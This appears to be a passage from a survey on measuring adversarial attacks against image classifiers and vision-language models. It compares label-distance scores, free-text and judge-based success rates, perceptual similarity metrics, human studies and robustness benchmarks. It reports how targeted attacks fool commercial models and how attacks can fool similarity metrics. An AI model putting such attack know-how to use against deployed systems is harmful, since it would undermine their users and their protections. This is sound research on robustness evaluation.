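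Networks with deeper links also tended to make errors that matched their weights better. Filus and colleagues show the shares of matching links only in plots, and eight networks is a small sample for establishing a trend. If the trend holds, DM predicts confusions better for some networks than for others.

Some of the odd links have visible causes. MaxViT linked toucan with green mamba, a snake, perhaps because both have green markings and live in similar surroundings. To explain such links, the researchers looked for the pictures of one class that matched the other class's weight vector best and worst. For the link between coral reef and rock beauty, a reef fish, the worst matches were a reef photographed from far away and a rock beauty out of water. The network had apparently learned to associate the fish with the reef because they appear together.

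Filus and Żarski also applied DM to the ordinary errors of six networks during training. Early on, the errors shifted quickly towards classes with similar weights. This similarity peaked and then fell slightly, although the networks still mostly confused classes with similar weights. By then they had stopped making many of the easy mistakes, and those that remained often involved unusual pictures, such as a dog in a plastic box, or wrong labels, such as a frying pan labelled as a wok.

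They also ranked the classes by WordNet path similarity instead of weights. With this ranking, errors on unaltered images had an average DM of about 0.25 once training settled. One transformer failed to learn the task because its learning rate was too high, and its errors averaged about 0.5, as random labels would.

These results support DM's rankings of the closest classes. A network's nearest classes by weight are often related in meaning, and many of its mistakes are between classes with similar weights. There is much less evidence about the order of distant classes, which make up most of the scale. The graphs in the semantic depth study leave out about 98% of the pairs, and the low rank correlations with WordNet suggest that the order of the distant pairs has little to do with meaning.

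### A different scale for every network

Each network has its own weights, so the same change of label can have a different DM on each. Filus and Domańska list the five classes closest to "tiger shark" in five networks. "Scuba diver" is third for ResNet101 and Swin, fourth for ConvNeXt and fifth for MobileViT, and isn't among the first five for VGG16. On ResNet101, labelling a tiger shark as a scuba diver scores 3/999, or 0.003. That makes it one of the mildest errors possible by this measure, though a person might consider it serious.

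Near the top of the list, these differences change DM by only a few thousandths. Further down they could be much larger, because so many classes have almost the same similarity. A DM of 0.3 on one network and 0.4 on another therefore doesn't prove that the second made worse errors. Filus and Cruz-Duarte reject network weights as a source of targets for this reason, but they still use the weights to score the damage and average the results over three networks. DM is more reliable for comparing several attacks on one network, because the lists then stay the same.

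Using one fixed set of lists for every network would solve the problem. Filus and Żarski's WordNet version does this, but it brings back WordNet's ties and uneven branches. The lists could also come from language-model embeddings, since building the tables of targets already requires computing the similarity of every pair of classes. But a fixed list built from CLIP's similarities would favour CLIP in a comparison of target sources, because CLIP's least similar targets would all score 1 by definition. A fair comparison would need lists from a source that wasn't used to choose any of the targets, such as people's judgements of which classes are alike.

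## Scoring attacks on models that name objects in free text

Class trees and weight vectors are useful for scoring only when a model chooses from a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model such as GPT-4o instead answers questions about an image, such as "What type of object is in this image?", in free text. If it answers "a couch" before an attack and "a sofa" afterwards, the attack counts as a success under the fooling rate because the strings differ, even though the model still recognises the object.

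*MAA* (2025) notes that these models can answer differently each time they are given the same input, so comparing strings could give a fooling rate above zero even without an attack.

Testers therefore have to judge how similar two answers are before they can count errors. Let $a_i$ and $a'_i$ be the answers before and after the attack, $t_i$ the text that the attacker wants, $s$ a similarity score from 0 to 1, and $T$ a threshold. The free-text versions of the fooling rate and the targeted success rate are then

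$$\mathrm{FR}_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s(a_i, a'_i) < T], \qquad \mathrm{TSR}_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s(a'_i, t_i) \geq T]$$

The formulas give the ordinary rates when $T$ is 1 and $s$ is 1 for identical strings and 0 for all others. The first formula looks like QI-Wup but uses similarity to determine whether there was an error, whereas QI-Wup uses it to determine whether an error is severe enough to count.

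### Turning answers back into classes

An evaluator can avoid scoring free text directly by converting each answer into a class. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* embeds the answer and every ImageNet class name, then chooses the nearest class. The evaluator can then apply any score based on WordNet or a class tree.

The same study also gave models all 1,000 class names and told them to pick one, but they sometimes answered with a name that wasn't on the list. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the study's corrected labels was 52.8% when the researchers counted those answers as wrong and 62.8% when they mapped them to the nearest class. For GPT-4o, the figures were 81.3% and 82.4%. Under the stricter rule, an attack would look successful even if it only made a model answer with a name that wasn't on the list.

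The nearest-class method has the opposite fault, because it assigns a class to every answer, however vague. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined failed attacks on three commercial models. Between 6% and 76% of the answers, depending on the attack and the model, used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". These attacks failed to produce the target description, but they may still have stopped the model from recognising the object. Mapping a vague answer to a class would hide this possible effect.

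### Comparing an answer with the true label

Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, compare answers with the true label directly. ("Open-world" here means only that the model can give any answer.) They tested 13 models on 10 datasets, without attacks, using four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Text inclusion | 1 if the answer contains the label as a string, otherwise 0 |
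| Llama inclusion | 1 if the language model Llama 3.2 3B accepts the answer, otherwise 0 |
| Semantic similarity | cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the label |
| Concept similarity | the highest cosine similarity between the label and any part of the answer |

Under text inclusion, the answer "sofa" does not match the label "couch", but "trash can" matches "can". Semantic similarity accounts for synonyms but gives long answers lower scores, because an answer such as "the object in the image is a sofa" contains words other than the object's name. Concept similarity corrects this by scoring only the best-matching part of the answer, but an answer that lists many objects then has more chances to match.

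The measures can rank models in opposite orders. These are the results for two models on photographs of cars and aircraft, where the label is the exact make or model:

| Model | Text inclusion | Llama inclusion | Semantic similarity | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0 | 76.7 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 12.9 | 60.7 | 45.1 | 62.3 |

Llama accepted about three quarters of LLaVA-OneVision's answers, although almost none contained the correct name. Many of the answers were probably generic, such as "a car". An attack that changed a precise answer to "a car" would therefore count as a success under text inclusion but usually not under Llama inclusion.

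Conti and colleagues combine two of the measures to separate such cases. They call an answer correct if Llama accepts it and specific if its concept similarity is at least 0.6, a threshold they chose arbitrarily:

| | Llama accepts the answer | Llama rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept similarity 0.6 or more** | correct and specific: "mobile phone" for a cellphone | wrong but specific: "pomeranian" for a pug |
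| **Concept similarity below 0.6** | correct but generic: "dog" for a pug | wrong and generic: "sofa" for a dalmatian |

Using this table before and after an attack would distinguish a loss of detail from a confusion between similar breeds, and both from a completely different answer. A fixed-label score can't record a loss of detail, because a classifier whose only labels are breeds can't answer "dog".

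Some "wrong" answers name another object in the picture. Conti and colleagues listed the contents of each image with a tagging program and found that between 30% and 60% of the answers in the "wrong and generic" group closely matched one of the tags. An attack may also only cause the model to name a different object in the picture. Comparing the new answer with everything in the original photograph would identify these cases.

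### Similarity to the attacker's text

Most attacks on vision-language models are targeted, so researchers compare the model's answer with a description the attacker chose. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Zhao, Pang and colleagues paired ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen captions from another collection. They asked each model what the image contained, then used CLIP's text encoder to measure the cosine similarity between its answer and the target caption. They used the embeddings to score the result, whereas Filus and Cruz-Duarte used similar embeddings to choose target classes.

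The scores need a baseline, because unrelated sentences don't score 0. The answers for unaltered photographs already had similarities of 0.39 to 0.46 to the random captions, averaged over five versions of CLIP. The strongest attack raised the score from 0.450 to 0.846 on BLIP and from 0.388 to 0.542 on LLaVA, which is 72% and 25% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score of 1. The raw score of 0.542 therefore makes the attack on LLaVA look more successful than it was.

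The scale also depends on the version of CLIP. BLIP-2's answers for unaltered photographs averaged 0.503 with one version, while LLaVA's answers under the strongest attack scored only 0.448 with another, so no single threshold could suit both. The strongest attack also directly increases the similarity between the answer and the target in a CLIP text encoder, so a high CLIP score partly measures whether the attack achieved its objective.

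For untargeted attacks, *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) measures how much the CLIP similarity between the original photograph and the model's caption falls after the attack. *MAA* instead compares the model's answers for the altered and unaltered images. It also reports a baseline from randomly shuffled images, which shows roughly how similar unrelated answers are.

### Keywords and language-model judges

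Li and colleagues wanted a keyword score that was less open to human bias and easier to reproduce than earlier ones. They wrote several keywords for each image by hand, such as "kid, eating, cake", and used GPT-4o to find them in the attacked model's description. GPT-4o could accept words with similar meanings, such as "chew" for "bite". If $K_i$ is the set of keywords for target image $i$ and $M_i$ the subset that GPT-4o finds, the keyword matching rate at threshold $T$ is

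$$\mathrm{KMR}_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|M_i|}{|K_i|} \geq T\right]$$

They used thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which they describe as at least one keyword, over half of them, and all of them.

Their second score uses a language model as a judge. The attacked model describes both the target image and the altered image, and the judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the rating exceeds 0.3. Here are the results for two attacks on GPT-4o, using 100 photographs:

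| Measure | AnyAttack | M-Attack (their own) |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of the keywords | 44% | 82% |
| At least half of the keywords | 20% | 54% |
| All the keywords | 4% | 13% |
| Judge, rating above 0.3 | 42% | 95% |

M-Attack's success rate therefore ranges from 13% to 95%, depending on the measure. The highest figure is generous, because the judge's instructions describe ratings of 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar" and require the same subject only for ratings of 0.5 or more. However, the low threshold doesn't seem to let many unrelated descriptions through. An older attack that hardly works on GPT-4o had a success rate of only 2% by this measure, although it matched at least a quarter of the keywords on 7% to 9% of the images.

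Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 images with several thresholds:

| Threshold | AnyAttack on GPT-4o | M-Attack on GPT-4o | AnyAttack on Claude 3.5 | M-Attack on Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 0.4 or 0.5 | 8.2% | 61.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.6 or 0.7 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

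On GPT-4o, M-Attack is about twice as successful as AnyAttack at a threshold of 0.3 and more than seven times as successful at 0.5. On Claude 3.5, the order of the two attacks reverses, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The rates at 0.4 and 0.5 are identical, as are those at 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge apparently used only a few distinct ratings. A small change in the threshold can therefore either have no effect or move the success rate by 25 points.

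Later studies kept the method but often raised the threshold. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the judge nearly the same instructions. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) requires a rating above 0.5 and repeats its tests at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Its attack had the highest success rate at every threshold, but at 0.8 it succeeded on only 20% of images, compared with 14% for M-Attack.

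### Two judges, the same answers

In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the success rate depends on the judge. They count a rating of at least 0.5 as a success and normally use the language model Qwen3.8-27B as the judge. By this measure, their strongest attack succeeded on 31% of images for GPT-6.1 Sol, 45% for Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the choice of measure still matters for current models.

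For six open models, a second judge, GPT-6.1 Terra, rated the same 36,000 pairs of descriptions as Qwen. On photographs from ObjectNet, a separate collection of everyday objects, an existing attack had an average success rate of 53.6% with Qwen as the judge and 68.6% with GPT. On two sets of ImageNet photographs, the rates were 72.6% with Qwen and 82.4% with GPT for one set, and 69.5% and 80.2% for the other. Each comparison used the same images, answers and threshold.

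Yet the two judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.937. GPT's ratings were 0.116 higher on average, but correlation ignores a constant difference. A pair that Qwen rates at 0.42 and GPT at 0.53 is a failure for one judge and a success for the other, even if both rank all the pairs in the same order. A high correlation between judges therefore does not show that their success rates are comparable.

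Comparisons made with a single judge are safer. On ObjectNet, Shahgir and colleagues' improved version of the attack beat the existing one by 5.9 points with Qwen as the judge and 4.4 with GPT. The average rating changed by similar amounts under the two judges, 0.033 and 0.029. The average also has the advantage of needing no threshold.

### Do the judges agree with people?

The best evidence that model judges agree with people comes from simple decisions about whether an answer is correct. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a model judge agreed on 99% of 300 answers with people who hadn't seen its verdicts. In all three disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the people accepted. These cases contradict the paper's conclusion that the judge doesn't create spurious wrong answers for the attack to exploit, but at 1% of the sample, they would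 hardly change a success rate.

Agreement on graded ratings seems to be weaker. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), which isn't about attacks, compared model judges' ratings with the average of two graduate students' ratings on 20 items. Depending on the task, the ratings matched exactly in 35% to 70% of cases and were within one point in 85% to 100%. The sample is tiny, but a one-point error can move an attack across a threshold.

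Other checks provide less evidence than they seem to. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of their keyword-matching outputs by hand, but this doesn't validate the judge's ratings from 0 to 1. *VisInject* (2026) describes calibrating its judge, DeepSeek, against a "human" labeller that was in fact another model, Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek rated the attack's influence one level lower than Claude did on about 30% of the pairs. It also knew which answer came from the attacked image, which could have affected its ratings. A more convincing test would have people rate a sample of descriptions without knowing which came from attacked images, then set each judge's threshold to match their decisions.

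### When the judge resembles the attacked model

Altered pixels can directly fool a judge that sees the altered image, but not one that reads only text. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) found that changing pixel values by at most 2 out of 255 could make CLIP rate pure noise as a better match for a text than an image generated to fit that text. *Break the Visual Perception* avoids this problem by scoring captions against the unaltered photograph.

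*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) scores attacks using the attacked model's own replies. The model receives an image and an altered text, and the attack succeeds if the model replies that they don't match. This avoids interpreting free text, but it counts a correct reply as a successful attack when the altered text no longer describes the image.

Text-only judging can depend on the attacked model too. Li et al. and Shahgir et al. take the description of the target image from the model under attack. This reduces differences in vocabulary, but a model that described both images as "an animal outdoors" would produce a perfect match even if the animals were different. Keywords written by people avoid this problem.

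A judge may also favour answers from related models. *Benchmarking Cross-Scale Perception Ability of Large Multimodal Models in Material Science* (2026) supplements GPT-4o's ratings with embedding similarity for this reason. Shahgir and colleagues' results contain a possible example. On ObjectNet, replacing the Qwen judge with GPT raised the existing attack's success rate by 11.7 points on Qwen3-VL and by 14.6 to 18.1 points on the other five models. The easiest of the six models to fool was Qwen3-VL under the Qwen judge but Gemma 4 under GPT. The Qwen judge may have found two descriptions more alike when a Qwen model had written both, but the study didn't test this explanation, and the differences were smaller on the ImageNet photographs.

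## Measuring whether the altered image still resembles the original

A change of label from "dog" to "truck" is an error only if the altered image still shows a dog. Every score for labels or free-text answers therefore also depends on comparing the altered image with the original.

Researchers hold the altered image to one of two standards. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) distinguish attacks that people can't notice from "unrestricted" attacks, which only have to leave the image's true class unchanged. A photograph of a dog with a conspicuous sticker added fails the first standard but meets the second, since people still see a dog.

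### Pixel norms and structural similarity

Most attacks keep within a limit on a pixel norm. The general formula for the distance between images $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\|x - x'\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 2 in the Lp norm gives L2, and letting $p$ grow without limit gives L∞. All these norms compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position in the other image, so they don't measure patterns across pixels.

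The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. If $\mu$ is a window's average pixel value, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance of the two windows, then

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x, x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2)}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, the lowest possible score is −1, and the score for a whole image is the average over its windows.

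Here is a small invented example, a row of six pixels that alternate between 50 and 200, like very fine stripes:

| Change | L2 | L∞ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 10 brighter | 24 | 10 | 0.997 |
| Stripes replaced by even grey (125) | 184 | 75 | 0.01 |
| Stripes shifted by one pixel | 367 | 150 | −0.99 |

Someone looking at a photograph of a finely striped shirt would hardly notice a one-pixel shift, but would notice if the stripes disappeared. Norms and SSIM, however, both score the shift as the larger change.

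SSIM can also be lower for real photographs that look alike than for ones that look different. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows two CIFAR-10 images that were slightly shifted or rotated. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values changed in each, although the pictures looked much the same. The SSIM between one original and its altered version was only 0.36. Photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait scored 0.95 against a version showing another person's face.

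Pixel norms can also put images of different classes too close together. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a handwritten 7 and 9 that differ in only 91 pixels. The L2 distance between them is 3.21, which is less than the distance between a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

### Small changes that alter what people see

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm at least guarantees that people see the same object. They asked 399 people to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. Separate groups saw the originals, ordinary adversarial examples, and images altered by about the same amount but designed to mislead people as well as the classifier. For L0, a researcher edited handwritten digits by hand. For L2 and L∞, an algorithm looked for images with low SSIM. The table shows how often people chose the correct label:

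| Norm | Size of the change | Originals | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, handwritten digits | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | a tenth of the pixel range | 91% | 79% | 36% |

At these limits, a small norm doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its label. However, the limits for CIFAR-10 were loose. On the same dataset, Laidlaw and colleagues used an L2 limit of 1, about a sixth as large, and an L∞ limit of 8/255, about a third as large. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people under lower limits.

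The ordinary L∞ attack wasn't meant to mislead people, but it still lowered their accuracy from 91% to 79%, so people may also have misread some of the images that fooled the classifier.

### Changes that people only just notice

A person can notice a change to an image long before it affects the label. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), participants pressed a key to strengthen a change to a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and stopped when they could just tell the altered version from the original. The analysis includes the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks. If a distance measure matched human perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be equally far from the original.

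One comparison ruled out every $L_p$ pixel norm as a measure of how noticeable a change is. When the change affected 288 red values scattered over the cat picture, people typically noticed it once each value had moved by 62. When it affected 288 red values around the cat's eyes, they typically noticed it at 37. Changing $n$ values by $a$ each gives a norm of $a \cdot n^{1/p}$, so if any of these norms predicted what people notice, both changes would have become noticeable at the same $a$.

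Sen and colleagues also rejected SSIM and the earth mover's distance, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's. The norm with $p = 3$ came closest to giving a constant distance, but its values still varied considerably.

Distances between a network's internal features did worst. On the macaw image, the just-noticeable distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a PGD perturbation. The features came from the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network PGD had attacked. PGD looks for changes that strongly affect the network, so it is not surprising that the features moved far while people saw little difference.

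### Distance between deep features

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) also compares features, but it takes them from several layers and rescales them first. Let $\hat g_l(x)_{ij}$ be the list of features at position $(i, j)$ in layer $l$, rescaled to length 1, and let $w_l$ and $h_l$ be the layer's width and height. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the distance is

$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_l \frac{1}{w_l h_l} \sum_{i,j} \big\|\hat g_l(x)_{ij} - \hat g_l(x')_{ij}\big\|^2}$$

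Suppose one layer has four positions, and the features at only one position change, from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Rescaled to unit length, they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which have a squared distance of 0.08. Averaging over the four positions gives 0.02, and the square root is about 0.14. If the features had doubled to (6, 8) instead, the distance would be 0. The original version of LPIPS also weights the features to fit human judgements.

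To test LPIPS on adversarial examples, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on images from seven attacks, each at three strengths. The share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance, computed using AlexNet. When the two images were identical, people called them different 4.1% of the time.

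The correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular picture. It also seems to contradict Sen and colleagues' poor result for features. The results probably differ because Laidlaw and colleagues used several layers of a network that wasn't under attack, while Sen and colleagues used a single layer of the attacked network.

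Laidlaw and colleagues built attacks that limit LPIPS distance instead of a pixel norm. The stronger one, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, maximizes the classifier's loss minus a penalty for exceeding the LPIPS limit. It fooled classifiers more often than any other attack that was equally noticeable to people. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier to 2.4%.

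LPIPS also measured different kinds of change on a roughly common scale. A classifier trained against LPIPS-limited attacks withstood all of five other attacks, including recolouring and small spatial distortions, on 32.5% of images. The figure was 12.3% for a classifier trained against L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained against L∞ attacks.

### Attacks on the metrics themselves

Newer metrics take their features from large models such as CLIP and usually measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two images. DreamSim combines three such models and fine-tunes them to match human judgments of image similarity.

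Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested these metrics on sets of three images. People had already judged which of two images was more like a third, the reference, and the metric had to make the same choice. The researchers then altered the reference by at most 4 out of 255 per pixel value to make the metric choose wrongly. They used two collections. NIGHTS has synthetic pictures that differ in features such as pose, colour and number of objects, while BAPPS has small patches of photographs with distortions such as those from image processing. The table shows agreement with people:

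| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| Robust CLIP, adjusted to NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

R-LPIPS and LipSim are earlier attempts at metrics that resist attack. The last two rows show a CLIP model after adversarial training on ImageNet. This training also improved the model's agreement with people on unaltered images, although adversarial training usually lowers accuracy in other tasks.

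The attack made DreamSim choose the wrong image almost every time, whereas guessing would agree with people half the time. The robust models do far better on NIGHTS, but even they fall below chance on BAPPS. The BAPPS result matters here because its distorted patches are closer to adversarial examples than the NIGHTS images, which differ in pose or number of objects.

These figures describe attacks aimed at the metric. An attack on a classifier may not mislead a separate metric as much, and people's answers followed LPIPS for the attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, including those that used LPIPS to limit how much the image changed. But an attacker who knows which metric a tester will use can try to fool both the classifier and the metric. Using a robust metric and having people check a sample of the images both reduce this risk.

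### Do the images look real to people?

Unrestricted attacks have no limit on pixel changes, so we can't rely on a small norm as evidence that their images look unaltered. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six of these attacks on 346 people. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. Each participant rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), for 34,600 ratings in all. Participants saw the images in random order, without the originals beside them.

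Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to judge whether an attack is imperceptible. The test starts from the assumption that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by more than 0.2, and an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. Failing to find a significant difference between the ratings isn't enough, because a study with five participants would rarely find one, even for a clumsy attack.

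None of the six attacks passed, including SemanticAdv. In the comparison by Shamsabadi and colleagues, SemanticAdv's images made to fool ResNet50 caused more errors between groups on AlexNet than FilterFool's did. Part of that advantage may therefore have come from changes that people can see.

The test was demanding because the attacks had to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which probably required larger changes than an ordinary network would. But it compares average ratings, so an attack can pass even if some of its images are crude. In the SemanticAdv experiment, real photographs had an average rating of 0.92. If about 6% of an attack's images were so crude that everyone rated them −2, and the rest looked as real as the originals, the average would fall by less than 0.2, and the attack could pass with enough participants.

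Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the images. It consistently flagged the altered images for four of the six attacks, so they recommend it only for preliminary screening.

### Does the image keep its label?

An image can look edited and still show the same object. Everyone might rate a green lizard recoloured purple at −2 and still call it a lizard. The six attacks failed the standard of imperceptibility, but the ratings don't show whether they preserved the labels.

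Fazlija and colleagues do include label preservation in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. The label that most people give must be the same for the original and the altered image, and the classifier must give the altered image a different one. If $h'_i$ is the label that most people give to altered image $i$, the share of attacks that meet these two conditions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[h'_i = y_i \ \text{and}\ \mathrm{post}_i \neq y_i]$$

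for images that the classifier and most people labelled correctly before the attack. Suppose an attack changes the classifier's label on 90 of 100 such images. Most people still give the original label to 70 of those 90 and see something else in the other 20. The fooling rate is 90%, but the attack has produced a genuine error on only 70% of the images.

The definition applies only to images with a single correct label, which excludes label changes such as "laptop" to "notebook". Fazlija and colleagues selected 2,966 photographs that show just one ImageNet object according to the relabelling by Beyer and colleagues.

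Of these studies, only Sharif and colleagues' asked people to name what the altered images showed. The rate above can't be calculated from its averages, because they don't pair people's answers with the classifier's errors for each image. In principle, a study could simply ask the participants who rate how real an image looks to choose a label for it too.

Images generated from scratch need this check even more, because they have no original. Hu and colleagues measured how closely each generated image resembled its non-adversarial partner, but this resemblance is only indirect evidence of what people would call the image.

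### One number for accuracy and similarity

Some researchers want a single score that rewards an attack for fooling the classifier and penalises it for changing the image. In *Latent Magic*, Zheng (2023) proposes the Similarity-Delta Measure (SDM) for attacks that use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The attack alters the code so that the rebuilt image fools the classifier. Zheng measures similarity with SSIM and avoids metrics based on deep features because an attack may fool those too.

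Let $A_0$ and $S_0$ be the accuracy and the average SSIM before the attack, and $A$ and $S$ the values after it. The relative losses are

$$\Delta A = \frac{A_0 - A}{A_0}, \qquad \Delta S = \frac{S_0 - S}{S_0}$$

and, apart from two small constants that prevent division by zero and the logarithm of zero,

$$\mathrm{SDM} = \frac{-\log(1 - \Delta A)}{\Delta S}$$

The printed formula lacks the minus sign and would give negative scores, although the published scores are positive. The logarithm reflects the idea that fooling the classifier on the last few images takes larger changes than fooling it on the first few. An attack keeps the same SDM if every halving of the remaining accuracy costs the same amount of similarity, as in this invented example:

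| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 80%, 40% | 80%, 20% | 80%, 5% |
| SSIM with the original | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **SDM** | **13.9** | **13.9** | **13.9** |

Attack A leaves the classifier with half of its accuracy and changes the images little. Attack C leaves it with almost none and changes the images four times as much, as measured by SSIM. Someone who wants to get an altered image past a human inspector would prefer A, while someone testing the limits of a classifier might prefer C. The SDM doesn't distinguish between the two attacks, and it doesn't depend on how close the new labels are to the old ones.

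The published scores have a further problem:

| Network under attack | PGD | Attack through the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 22.5 | 153.8 |
| FocalNet | 14.8 | 149.8 |
| ViT-B | 21.7 | 225.3 |

The two columns use different baselines. For PGD, $S_0$ is 1, so every loss of similarity counts. For the new attack, $S_0$ is the SSIM between the original and the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction, so the blurring that the autoencoder itself causes doesn't count. Zheng concedes that the comparison isn't fair but still takes the gap as some evidence that the new attack is superior.

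The published accuracies allow an estimate of how much the baseline matters. On ConvNeXt, PGD lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 1.1%, so its SDM of 22.5 implies an SSIM of about 0.81. The autoencoder attack lowered accuracy to 2.0%, and its score implies that SSIM fell by about 2.4% from its own baseline. Zheng doesn't report the SSIM of the ordinary reconstruction, but if it was below about 0.86, the autoencoder attack would score lower than PGD once both used a baseline of 1.

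This estimate assumes that the constant inside the logarithm is 0.001, as in Zheng's definition of the measure. The description of the experiments gives 0.999, but that value would mean that PGD's SSIM fell by only about 0.00004.

Zheng found that the score is also unstable when the relative loss of accuracy is below 60% or above 99.5%. Some of the strongest attacks fall close to the upper limit or beyond it. On ViT-B, for instance, the autoencoder attack left only 2 of 1,000 images correctly classified. If it had left 4, with the same SSIM, its score would have been about a tenth lower.

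Because the SDM uses SSIM, it is also subject to SSIM's errors. The portrait with another person's face had an SSIM of 0.95, the same as attack A. A face-recognition system that named the new person would be right, but the SDM would give the change a good score, as a successful attack with little loss of similarity. Plotting accuracy against similarity at several attack strengths, with people's labels for a sample of the images, would avoid this error and the need to choose a fixed weighting between accuracy and similarity.

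## Whether similarity should count: plain fooling rates and task costs

A tester who doubts that similarity is the right measure of an error can instead count every change of label equally, or weight each error by the harm it would do in a particular task.

### The case for counting every change

A classifier $f$ is robust on an image $x$ if no perturbation within the limit changes its label:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

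Any change of label breaks this condition, no matter how similar the two classes are. Mopuri and colleagues, who proposed QI-Wup and QI-Vis, concede that "from the robustness perspective, all label flippings should be treated equally".

The plain count needs no WordNet, no language model and no similarity threshold. It also makes attacks easy to combine. Suppose one attack fools a network on 40 of 100 images, another fools it on 45, and 30 of those images are the same. Together they fool it on 55, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 45%.

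For some classifiers, researchers can go further and prove that no attack within the limit will succeed. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an image many times and outputs the most frequent label. If $p_A$ is the probability of that label under noise of standard deviation σ, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

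can change the label. ($\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability.) With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.80 and $p_B$ = 0.15, the certified radius $r$ is 0.47.

### What benchmarks report

The best-known public leaderboard for robust classifiers, *RobustBench* (2020), uses the plain count. Its stated aim is a standardised benchmark, because evaluations are often faulty and overstate robustness. It tests every network with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, and also accepts attacks designed for a particular defence. It aims to report the "best known robust accuracy" for each model, which in practice means the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has achieved.

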